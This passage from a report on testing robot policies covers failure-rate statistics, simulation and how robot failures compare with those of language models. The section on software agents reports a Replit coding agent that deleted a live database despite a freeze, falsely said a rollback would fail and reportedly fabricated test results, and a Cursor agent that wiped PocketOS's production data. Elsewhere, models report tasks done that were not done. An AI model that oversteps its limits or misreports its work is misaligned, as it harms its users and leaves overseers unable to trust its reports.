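The helper can also be another model. In Larchenko and colleagues' first design for the 2026 contest, GPT-6.1 Sol watched the cameras and called GPT-6 Astra when the policy made no progress. Astra could then steer the robot for up to 30 seconds, at most three times per episode. The researchers found no gain they could attribute to Astra's help. On two tasks that required attaching parts precisely, all eight episodes scored zero because control returned to a policy that couldn't do the precise step.

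Handing the whole task to Astra worked much better. On 14 hard tasks, it met 64% of the goal conditions on average, compared with 11% for the policy. Astra had practised each task beforehand and wrote short programs to move the robot. But a typical episode cost tens of dollars and took 17 times as long as the robot's motion alone, with the simulation paused while Astra computed. In the physical world, coffee would cool and a falling cup would keep falling during those pauses.

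Companies therefore still use people. The laundry robot is 92% autonomous, so one operator could look after 12 robots if their calls for help never overlapped. But if ten robots each need help 8% of the time, independently of one another, two or more need it at once about 19% of the time. With five robots, the figure is 5%. Operators also need time to understand each scene before they can correct the robot. If that takes 20 seconds and the laundry robot needs thirty ten-second corrections an hour, each robot takes up 15 minutes of the operator's hour, and one person can serve four at most.

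In a home, a remote operator is also a stranger who can see inside. When 1X opened orders for its humanoid NEO in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month, it included remote help. If NEO can't do a chore, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee sees through the robot's cameras and steers it. 1X promised that operators would connect only with the owner's approval, and that owners could blur people in the picture and mark rooms as off limits.

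These sessions also give 1X recordings of chores its policy can't yet do, made in the homes where it has to learn them. Blurring more of the picture gives the owner more privacy but makes the operator's job harder and the recording less useful. A clean kitchen looks the same whether the policy or the operator cleaned it, so counting finished chores doesn't measure autonomy. Operator minutes per hour of robot work would be a better measure.

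## How often a policy fails: estimating rare failures from few trials

Many of the success rates in the sections above come from 10 to 50 rollouts, which is normal in robotics. For *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025), the Toyota Research Institute ran about 1,800 rollouts on real robots and over 47,000 in simulation to find out whether a policy does better at one task if it has first trained on many others. These rollouts were enough to measure large differences between policies, but not rare failures.

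### How Toyota ran the test

A large behaviour model is the institute's name for a policy trained on many tasks at once, in this case on about 1,700 hours of robot recordings. The researchers fine-tuned it on one task at a time and compared it with policies trained on that task alone. The robot had two arms at a table, and its jobs ranged from moving a kiwi to coring and slicing an apple. Each comparison on the real robot went as follows:

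1. A screen overlays the live camera image on a picture of the planned starting scene, and the operator moves the objects until the two match.
2. Every policy in the comparison attempts the task once from this scene, in random order. The operator restores the scene between attempts and doesn't know which policy is running.
3. The operator ends an attempt when the robot succeeds, does something dangerous or gets stuck.
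4. The operator answers yes-or-no questions about the attempt, such as whether the robot grasped the apple.
5. The cycle repeats with a new scene until each policy has made 50 attempts.

Testing the policies in random order spreads the effects of changes in lighting and hardware, such as a slipped camera, about equally among them. The operator should also not know which policy is running, because the operator decides when a robot is stuck and might otherwise wait longer for the policy that the laboratory hopes will perform best.

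### What 50 rollouts could distinguish

With 50 rollouts, Barreiros and colleagues report, the 95% confidence interval for a success rate is usually 20 to 30 percentage points wide. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% error level, each policy needs roughly

$$n \approx 7.85\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent rollouts. On the kiwi task, the fine-tuned model succeeded in 82% of real attempts and the single-task policy in 44%, a gap that about 20 rollouts each would reveal. When the task was to turn a mug the right way up, the rates were 88% and 84%. Confirming a gap that small would take about 1,200 rollouts each.

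Pooling the tasks gave larger samples, and the fine-tuned model then did better both in simulation and on the real robots. Results on single tasks were less clear. In simulation, with 200 rollouts per task, it was measurably better on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions and on 10 of 16 when the researchers changed the lighting, textures and camera positions. It did worse on one task in each condition.

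The reported intervals don't include variation between training runs, because the researchers trained each policy only once. The researchers also didn't adjust for the number of tasks compared. If two policies were equally good on 16 tasks, a test with a 5% error rate on each task would falsely find at least one difference 56% of the time. After the evaluation, they found a mistake in how they had scaled the training data. Repeating the real tests would have cost too much, so they checked the mistake's effect in a smaller simulated test, where it was small under normal conditions.

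The time limit also changed the results. In simulation, each rollout had a fixed limit, while on the real robot the operator decided when to stop. When the researchers applied the simulator's limit to the real recordings of the mug task, the single-task policy's success rate fell from 84% to 46%, a much bigger change than the gap between the two policies.

### From a clean run to an upper bound

Suppose a policy completes 50 rollouts without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^{50}$. The upper bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%. For $n$ trials,

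$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

With $n = 50$, this gives 5.8%. A policy that fails more often than that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. Solving for $n$ instead gives the number of clean trials needed to show that the failure rate is below $p$:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

For 0.1%, the exact result is 2,995 trials. At two minutes each, that is about 100 hours of robot time.

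| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure | Time at two minutes each | Failures at this rate in 1,000 cycles a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1 hour | 100 |
| 5% | 59 | 2 hours | 50 |
| 1% | 299 | 10 hours | 10 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 hours | 1 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,000 hours | one every ten days |

Customers care about the last column. The investor's essay *Fifty Failures a Day* takes its title from a warehouse that runs a robot a thousand times a day with 95% success, so a person has to step in fifty times. Even 50 laboratory trials without a failure can't rule out 58 failures a day at that volume. The warehouse would complete 2,995 cycles in three days, so deployment can reveal a failure rate that a laboratory would need weeks to measure, if someone records the failures.

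A policy also has to be much better than required to be likely to pass the test. One with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. For a 75% chance, its true failure rate can be no higher than about 1 in 10,000.

When some trials do fail, the same reasoning gives the Clopper-Pearson bound. For $k$ failures in $n$ trials, the bound is the failure rate at which $k$ or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time:

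$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j} = 0.05$$

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), a method for testing policies whose inner workings the buyer can't see, gives the solution as a quantile of the beta distribution, $p = B_{0.95}(k+1,\,n-k)$. A spreadsheet can compute this, and when $k = 0$ it reduces to the formula above.

| Failures in 50 trials | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
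| 0 | 0% | 5.8% |
| 1 | 2% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 4% | 12.1% |
| 5 | 10% | 19.9% |

GS and colleagues warn against the textbook method of approximating the results with a bell curve, because it is inaccurate for success rates near 0% and 100%. If a policy succeeds in every trial, the method gives a confidence interval of zero width, which implies that the policy never fails.

If a single trial fails, it takes many more trials to show that the failure rate is low. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 4,740 trials if one of them fails and about 6,300 if two do.

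### Why the formula flatters

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but fifty rollouts in a laboratory usually share a robot, an operator, a room and an afternoon. Suppose that on one day in ten the low sun shines into the camera and the policy fails half of its attempts, while on other days it never fails. Its true failure rate is 5%. The chance of 50 clean trials depends on how the tester spreads them out:

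| Schedule | Chance of no failure in 50 trials |
|---|---|
| All in one afternoon | 90% |
| Ten on each of five days | 59% |
| One on each of fifty days | 8% |

Only the last row agrees with the formula. Statisticians estimate how many independent trials a clustered sample is worth with

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of trials per day and $\rho$ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between days. Here $\rho$ is 0.47, so 50 trials in one afternoon are worth about two independent ones.

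The conditions in the test may also differ from those in use. If the tests cover a share $w$ of the situations that the robot will meet, the most that they can establish is

$$p_{\text{use}} \le w\,p_{\text{tested}} + (1-w)$$

because nothing is known about the rest. A site where 1% of the situations are new to the robot could see up to 11 failures in 1,000 cycles, even if the robot has proved a rate of 0.1% on everything else. Toyota's tests under changed conditions don't close this gap. The researchers chose changes that were easy to stage, and avoided those that made the policy fail from most starting positions, because a test that every policy fails can't rank them. That is sensible for a comparison, but it leaves out the conditions most likely to cause trouble in use.

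People also make mistakes when they score rollouts. A second group at Toyota re-scored about a quarter of the real rollouts and disagreed with 2.3% of the verdicts on success. At that rate, 2,995 trials would contain about 70 disputed verdicts, while a policy with a 0.1% failure rate would fail about three times. An easier task with a clearer criterion would produce fewer disputes, but scoring errors still have to be much rarer than the failures being measured.

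A bound on the failure rate applies only to the tested version of the policy, on the same robot in the same condition. If the developer retrains the network or the gripper wears, the bound may no longer hold.

### Stopping early

A sequential test checks the results as they come in and stops once the evidence is strong enough. Repeating an ordinary test this way produces too many false positives. Someone who looks five times during an experiment, and declares a winner if the difference is ever significant at the 5% level, will be wrong about 14% of the time when there is no difference.

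Abraham Wald's sequential test, developed in the 1940s, updates a score after each trial. Suppose a customer would accept a robot that fails 10% of the time and wants to reject one that fails 30% of the time. The score starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and each failure by 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33. The score is therefore how many times more likely the results are at a 10% failure rate than at a 30% rate. The customer accepts the robot when the score reaches 19 and rejects it when the score falls to 1/19, which keeps the chance of either mistake at about 5%. Twelve successes in a row are enough to accept, and three failures in a row are enough to reject. On average, the test takes roughly 23 trials for a robot that fails 10% of the time and 17 for one that fails 30% of the time, compared with about 40 for a test of fixed length.

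Toyota used a related test that compares the paired results of two policies, but still reported 50 rollouts for each. The test's main benefit there was that it kept the chance of finding a false difference to at most 5% in small samples.

Sequential tests save few trials when failures are rare. If the two rates to tell apart are 0.01% and 0.1%, each success raises the score by less than 0.1%, and the robot needs about 3,270 successes in a row to pass. The test can still reject a bad policy quickly, since one that fails 5% of the time fails once on average in its first 20 trials.

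### Adding simulated trials

Simulated trials are cheap, but they can be badly wrong. Toyota's fine-tuned model succeeded at the kiwi task in 82% of real attempts and 9% of simulated ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, present SureSim, a method that uses real trials to correct the simulator's error. The tester recreates each real scene in simulation and runs the policy in both, then runs many more scenes in simulation only. In its simpler form, the estimate of the real success rate is

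$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=n+1}^{n+N} f_i$$

$Y_i$ is 1 if the policy succeeded in real scene $i$ and 0 if it failed, and $f_i$ is the result in the simulated copy. The first term is the simulator's average error on the $n$ paired scenes, and the second is the success rate in the $N$ extra simulations.

Suppose the policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 extra simulations. In 40 paired scenes, it succeeds 34 times in simulation and 30 times in reality, so the simulator overestimates the success rate by 10 percentage points and the corrected estimate is 70%. The precision of this estimate depends on how often the two results differ in the same scene. If they differ in only 6 of the 40, the estimate is about as precise as one from 51 real trials, so the tester needs 22% fewer real trials. If they differ in 10, the correction adds so much noise that the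 40 real trials alone would give a more precise estimate. The same is true of the kiwi task, even under the generous assumption that the robot solved in reality every scene it solved in simulation.

Badithela and colleagues report that SureSim reduced the number of real trials needed by 20% to 25% in tests of a single-task policy and of $\pi_0$ fine-tuned on several tasks. They also describe a case where the simulator was too inaccurate to help. The guarantee holds only if the test scenes are drawn independently from the conditions the robot will meet, so the objection about a single afternoon applies here too.

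Simulation saves few real trials when failures are rare. If simulated and real outcomes match in all 50 paired scenes, the real robot could still fail where the simulated one succeeds in up to 5.8% of scenes. Ruling out a 0.1% rate of such failures still takes about 3,000 real trials.

### Searching for the edge of failure

A tester can search for the conditions that cause failures instead of sampling ordinary conditions and waiting for a failure. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) does this in simulation for a pick-and-place program, varying eight factors that include the object's weight, size and friction and the number of obstacles.

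The search has two stages. The first spreads 20,000 trials evenly over the possible conditions, half of them on each of two robot arms. The software then divides the range of each factor into ten parts and keeps those in which the success rate lies between 30% and 70%. The second stage puts another 10,000 trials into this border region, all on one of the arms. From the results, Kim fits a formula for the friction coefficient at which an object of mass $m$ kilograms is as likely to fail as to succeed:

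$$\mu^*(m) = \frac{1.469+0.419\,m}{3.691-1.400\,m}$$

A half-kilogram object needs a friction coefficient of about 0.56, and a one-kilogram object needs about 0.82. An engineer could turn this into a rule about which goods the robot may handle. The whole search took less than 14 hours on one graphics card.

The second stage improved the fitted model only modestly. Given one failed and one successful trial at random, the model ranks the failed one as riskier 78% of the time, up from 75% after the first stage alone. The controller was also a scripted program, not a learned policy. Kim tested seven VLAs on 68 scenarios, and all of them failed every time, while the scripted program succeeded in all 68. One of the VLAs had succeeded in 98% of trials in another simulator, so the failures may come from a mismatch between the model and the new simulator. Without any successes, there is no border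 between success and failure to map. A learned policy is likely to have a less regular border than a script, since its failures can depend on the colour of a tablecloth as well as on friction.

A search like this shows where a robot fails, but its success rate in the border region doesn't measure how often it will fail at work. To estimate that, the tester has to know how common each condition is. Suppose 1% of a warehouse's goods are heavy and slippery, and the robot drops 60 of 100 such items in a test. From those 100 trials, the tester can estimate that these goods cause failures in about 0.6% of all cycles, or six a day at 1,000 cycles a day. The total failure rate may be higher, because the calculation includes only the conditions that someone thought to test.

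Predictive red-teaming looks for a policy's weak points without running the robot. An image editor alters photographs of the workspace, for example by changing the lighting or adding clutter, and software uses the policy's reaction to the edited images to estimate how much its performance would drop. Badithela and colleagues report that the predicted ranking of these changes agrees well with the real one. Testers can use the ranking to choose which conditions to try first on the real robot, but it isn't a failure rate, and an edited photograph can't show that a box is heavier or a floor more slippery.

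### How bad a failure is

Neither a success rate nor a bound on it measures damage. Toyota's rate counts a rollout that ended in dangerous behaviour the same as one in which the robot got stuck. In Kim's simulations of one arm, 38% of the failures were timeouts and 20% were collisions. If a new version of the policy turned some of the timeouts into collisions, the success rate would stay the same.

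GS and colleagues count an episode as failed if the policy misses its goal or exceeds a safety limit. This catches a policy that stays within the limits by giving up at once, but the combined rate doesn't separate the two kinds of failure. Kim separately requires zero collisions. By the formula for clean runs, a policy that passes 68 scenarios without a collision could still collide in up to 4.3% of its cycles, or 43 times a day at the busy site.

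Each kind of failure therefore needs its own bound, and the most serious kinds need the lowest bounds. Showing that a robot injures someone less than once in a million cycles would take about three million cycles without an injury. At two minutes per cycle, that is 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years for one robot running continuously. Limits on speed and force are easier to verify, because an engineer can measure how hard the arm pushes without waiting for an accident.

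## How robot failures resemble and differ from those of text-only models

The harm a model's mistake can do depends on what stands between its output and the world. A chatbot writes an answer, and a person reads it before anything else happens. A software agent runs commands on a computer, often with nobody checking each one. A robot policy moves a machine. (The coding agents in RUIBench were both of the last two, since they wrote programs that moved an arm.)

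A chatbot's mistake does damage only if a reader acts on it. Readers don't catch every mistake, and someone who follows wrong advice about a medicine can suffer lasting harm. By default, software agents and robot policies act without a person checking each action first.

### Lasting harm without a body

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, despite a freeze on all changes. It then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent reportedly also fabricated test results, which resembles the false success claims of the language models that operate robots.

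In April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the same command wiped the backups and that the outage lasted 30 hours. The cloud provider, Railway, later restored the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) explains that Railway kept data deleted through its website for 48 hours, but immediately erased data deleted through the programming interface that the agent used. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that interface.

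Irreversibility is therefore a matter of degree. A deletion is permanent if no copy survives, and nobody can take back a leaked password, while a robot can refold a badly folded T-shirt. But because a computer can keep an exact copy of data, Railway could change its software to make deletions reversible for 48 hours, and no software change can make dropping a glass reversible in this way.

Developers can instead restore some of the checking that a chatbot's reader provides. After the deletion, Replit said it was working on a mode in which the agent only plans and discusses changes. Similarly, *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) notes that when a language model writes a robot's controller as a program, people can read and edit it before it runs. In *World Action Agent* (2026), a model inspects and revises its planned actions in a visual workspace before the robot moves.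 Such checks can catch a planned path that would hit a vase, but they are less likely to catch a grip that is too weak, because the force needed depends on friction nobody has measured.

### The cases side by side

The chatbot column describes ordinary questions and answers. The entries in the other two columns name the case they come from.

| | Chatbot with a reader | Software agent | Robot policy |
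|---|---|---|---|
| Time | The reader waits | PocketOS: the data stayed as it was until the command, which took nine seconds | Robot run with added delay: a part on a belt can move almost 19 cm between an image and the last action based on it |
| Reversibility | The reader can ignore the answer | Replit: a rollback recovered the data | Espresso-making robot: spilled coffee stays spilled |
| What is observed | The text of the conversation | Replit: exact database records | Robots on tasks that need memory: images that don't show what is in a closed drawer |
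| How success is checked | The reader judges | Replit: trying the rollback exposed the false report | RUIBench: a second look at the final images caught 70% to 81% of false claims |
| Cost of a test | Seconds | Replit: a separate development database now allows tests without risk to live data | Toyota's comparison: about 1,800 real rollouts, each with a scene to reset |
| Ageing | The network doesn't wear, but its facts go out of date | PocketOS: the same delete command now behaves differently | Humanoid in a car plant: forearms failed, and joints and cameras can drift |
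| Severity | Depends on what the reader does | PocketOS: a 30-hour outage | Figure AI lawsuit: allegedly enough force to fracture a skull |

The table omits the steering network, the laundry and warehouse robots, and the runtime monitors because their problems have close counterparts in text. A chatbot writes its answer piece by piece, using each piece as input for the next, so an early mistake can cause more mistakes later, much as a small steering error did in Pomerleau's van. An unfamiliar question can mislead a chatbot as an unfamiliar tablecloth can mislead a robot arm, and in both cases the output has the right form and no program reports an error. Most alarms from a monitor that watches chatbots are also false when failures are rare.

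### What stays special to bodies

The physical world keeps moving while a model computes. In *Claude plays robotics*, a study by the AI company Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave general language models control of several simulated robots and one real one. Balancing a legged robot took about 83 commands a second. Even without extended reasoning, the models managed one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. The researchers therefore paused the simulation during each computation, which can't be done in the physical world. A database can also change while a text-only agent is computing, if other people are using it, but a legged robot can fall simply because its next command is late. A stationary arm next to stationary dishes doesn't have this problem, and the researchers saw no need to pause the simulation for it.

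A second difference is that robots have to control contact forces. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra operating two real arms in 16 household tasks, with three attempts at each. It succeeded in 80% of attempts at placing and aligning objects and 48% at tasks that also required controlling a force, such as wiping a whiteboard. It failed all 12 attempts at tasks where it also had to let go of an object and grip it again partway through, such as unscrewing a bottle cap.

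Astra received no force measurements or depth images. It could control only how far the gripper closed, and had to judge the effect on the object from pictures and joint readings. It handled an orange successfully in all three real attempts but never lifted a piece of jelly. It also failed every attempt to hang a hat on a rack, one of the placing tasks, because it didn't line up the hat's opening with the branch. By the formula for clean runs, 12 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 22%.

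The third difference is that a software agent can query a database for the exact number of rows it holds, while a robot's log shows where the gripper went but not what happened to the object. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated task in which a model brought the gripper to within 2.8 millimetres of its target above a tray, but without the ball it was supposed to be carrying. The simulator could detect this because it tracks every contact. A real robot has to infer from its sensors whether it is holding the object, and some tests reproduce that condition. In one evaluation in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), the model received a head-camera image, the robot's state and the task text, but not the positions of objects, the contacts or the score.

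### General models at the controls

Berman and colleagues also tested direct control of a simulated arm on 40 kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. After each movement, the model received an image and readings from the gripper's force sensors, and it replied with the hand's next movement. Newer models were generally better at reaching, touching and grasping the right object, but they completed the full task in only 0% to 5.5% of 200 attempts. The best of them, Claude Mythos Preview, touched and grasped objects less often than Claude Opus 4.6 but finished more tasks, so success on the early steps is at best a rough guide to whether a model will complete the task.

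Mythos Preview's failures were partly due to a missing measurement. When the researchers gave it a cursor to move over the gripper camera's image and read off the object and distance at that point, its success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Depth maps and outlines drawn around the objects made little difference.

The models did far better when they supervised MolmoAct, a VLA already trained to move the arm. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model accepted, changed or replaced it. But every combination did worse on the 40 tasks than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview lowered performance more than some weaker models did because it overrode good proposals too often. On three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed by itself, several models had some successes, and Mythos Preview had the most. Supervision therefore helped only where the policy failed on its own, and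 a deployed system would need a way to detect those cases.

When a model controls a robot, an ordinary error in reading an image can lead to a collision, whereas in a chat window it would produce a wrong sentence. In a test on a real four-legged robot, a Unitree Go2, the model Grok 4.1 Fast was looking for a table marked with a blue X. It mistook the table's reflection in a glass door for the table and sent the robot towards the glass. The researchers stopped the robot before it hit the door.

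Huang and colleagues' study covers newer models. Their Embodied Agent Arena tests ten models on 1,000 cases, ranging from questions about pictures to control of simulated robots. GPT-6 Astra did best at planning, completing 80.3% of 157 tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 did best at manipulation, completing 47.8% of 182. These scores can't be compared with the 5.5% in Anthropic's study, because the tasks and controls differ and some Arena tasks supply ready-made skills.

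The Arena also shows that how well a model answers questions about a scene is a poor predictor of how well it acts in it. Qwen-Max and Astra scored almost the same on spatial questions, 68.9% and 69.4%, but Qwen-Max completed 9.3% of the manipulation tasks and Astra 41.8%.

Huang and colleagues traced where the models failed. Some lost hold of an object and had to restart that step. One model cleaned a piece of soap and put it in the bathtub, but the task required the bathtub's basin, and the model met one of three conditions. Others stopped too early. When told to seat a simulated person on a couch, two models issued the sit command and reported the task done, although the person wasn't seated.

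The researchers used a set of tasks with five goals in a row to separate bad code from bad control. Of 100 episodes, 65 contained a programming error. The model later got its code to run in 62 of those, but completed all five goals in only three. Of 30 episodes without any programming error, 24 failed. These results suggest that the ability to write valid code, which language models learn from text, removes one obstacle but leaves most of the others.

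### What better models could fix, and what they couldn't

One view is that better general models will remove most of these failures. The strongest evidence is how fast the models have improved. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 42 simulated tasks without any robot training. Its average success rate was 22.5%, compared with 0.9% for GPT-5.5 using the same controls and 19.3% for the best of 40 publicly listed robot policies. Astra received a written description of each task and its scoring, which the listed policies did not, so part of its lead over them may come from that.

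Astra could also adapt. In eight scenes that it could solve, the researchers secretly reversed the direction of its movement commands, though the limits listed in its instructions also changed and may have given it a hint. It still succeeded in four, and in one of those it noted that it had been confusing forward and back. A policy with memory can avoid Simchowitz and colleagues' worst case by adapting in this way.

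Several of the ten cases fit this position. Many of the Spa-Bench failures came from not choosing the right object. The robots that forgot their recipe steps improved with written notes, and a second look at the final images caught most of the false claims in RUIBench. General models have been getting better at choosing, remembering and judging. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* argues that a trained policy can do only what its demonstrations cover.

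The other position is that physical data, sensing and hardware are separate limits. Zhang and colleagues' own results also support this view. On precision tasks, Astra succeeded in 4% of attempts, while a trained policy called GalaxeaVLA succeeded in 20%. On a tower-building task, Astra succeeded in 2% and the best trained policy in 79%. Showing Astra a demonstration lowered its success rate from 23% to 18% with images and to 13% with text, which would make sense if it already understood the tasks but couldn't carry them out. Zhang and colleagues stopped testing on real robots after unsafe movements damaged equipment. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) likewise finds Astra far behind trained policies on one benchmark, and concludes that general reasoning doesn't ensure reliable control of a particular body.

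The espresso-making robot improved through practice and corrections at the machine, which supports the case for physical data. *World Action Agent* says more generally that robot control typically needs such data, and that skills transfer poorly between bodies of different shapes. The cases of the humanoid's forearm and the lawsuit involve hardware. A better model might slow the robot near people or request recalibration, but it can't repair a cracked cable or make a heavy arm lighter. It also can't reduce the number of trials needed to show that failures are rare, and a larger model may increase inference delay.

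The two positions are hardest to separate on sensing. A picture doesn't show how heavy a carton is, but a good model could nudge the carton and watch how it moves. In one of Zhang and colleagues' episodes, Astra moved its idle arm so that the wrist camera could see a rack that the other arm was blocking, a tactic its instructions had suggested in general terms. This approach works when looking or touching is harmless. But the robot can learn how much force the jelly can withstand only by squeezing it, and without a force sensor it finds the limit only when the jelly breaks.
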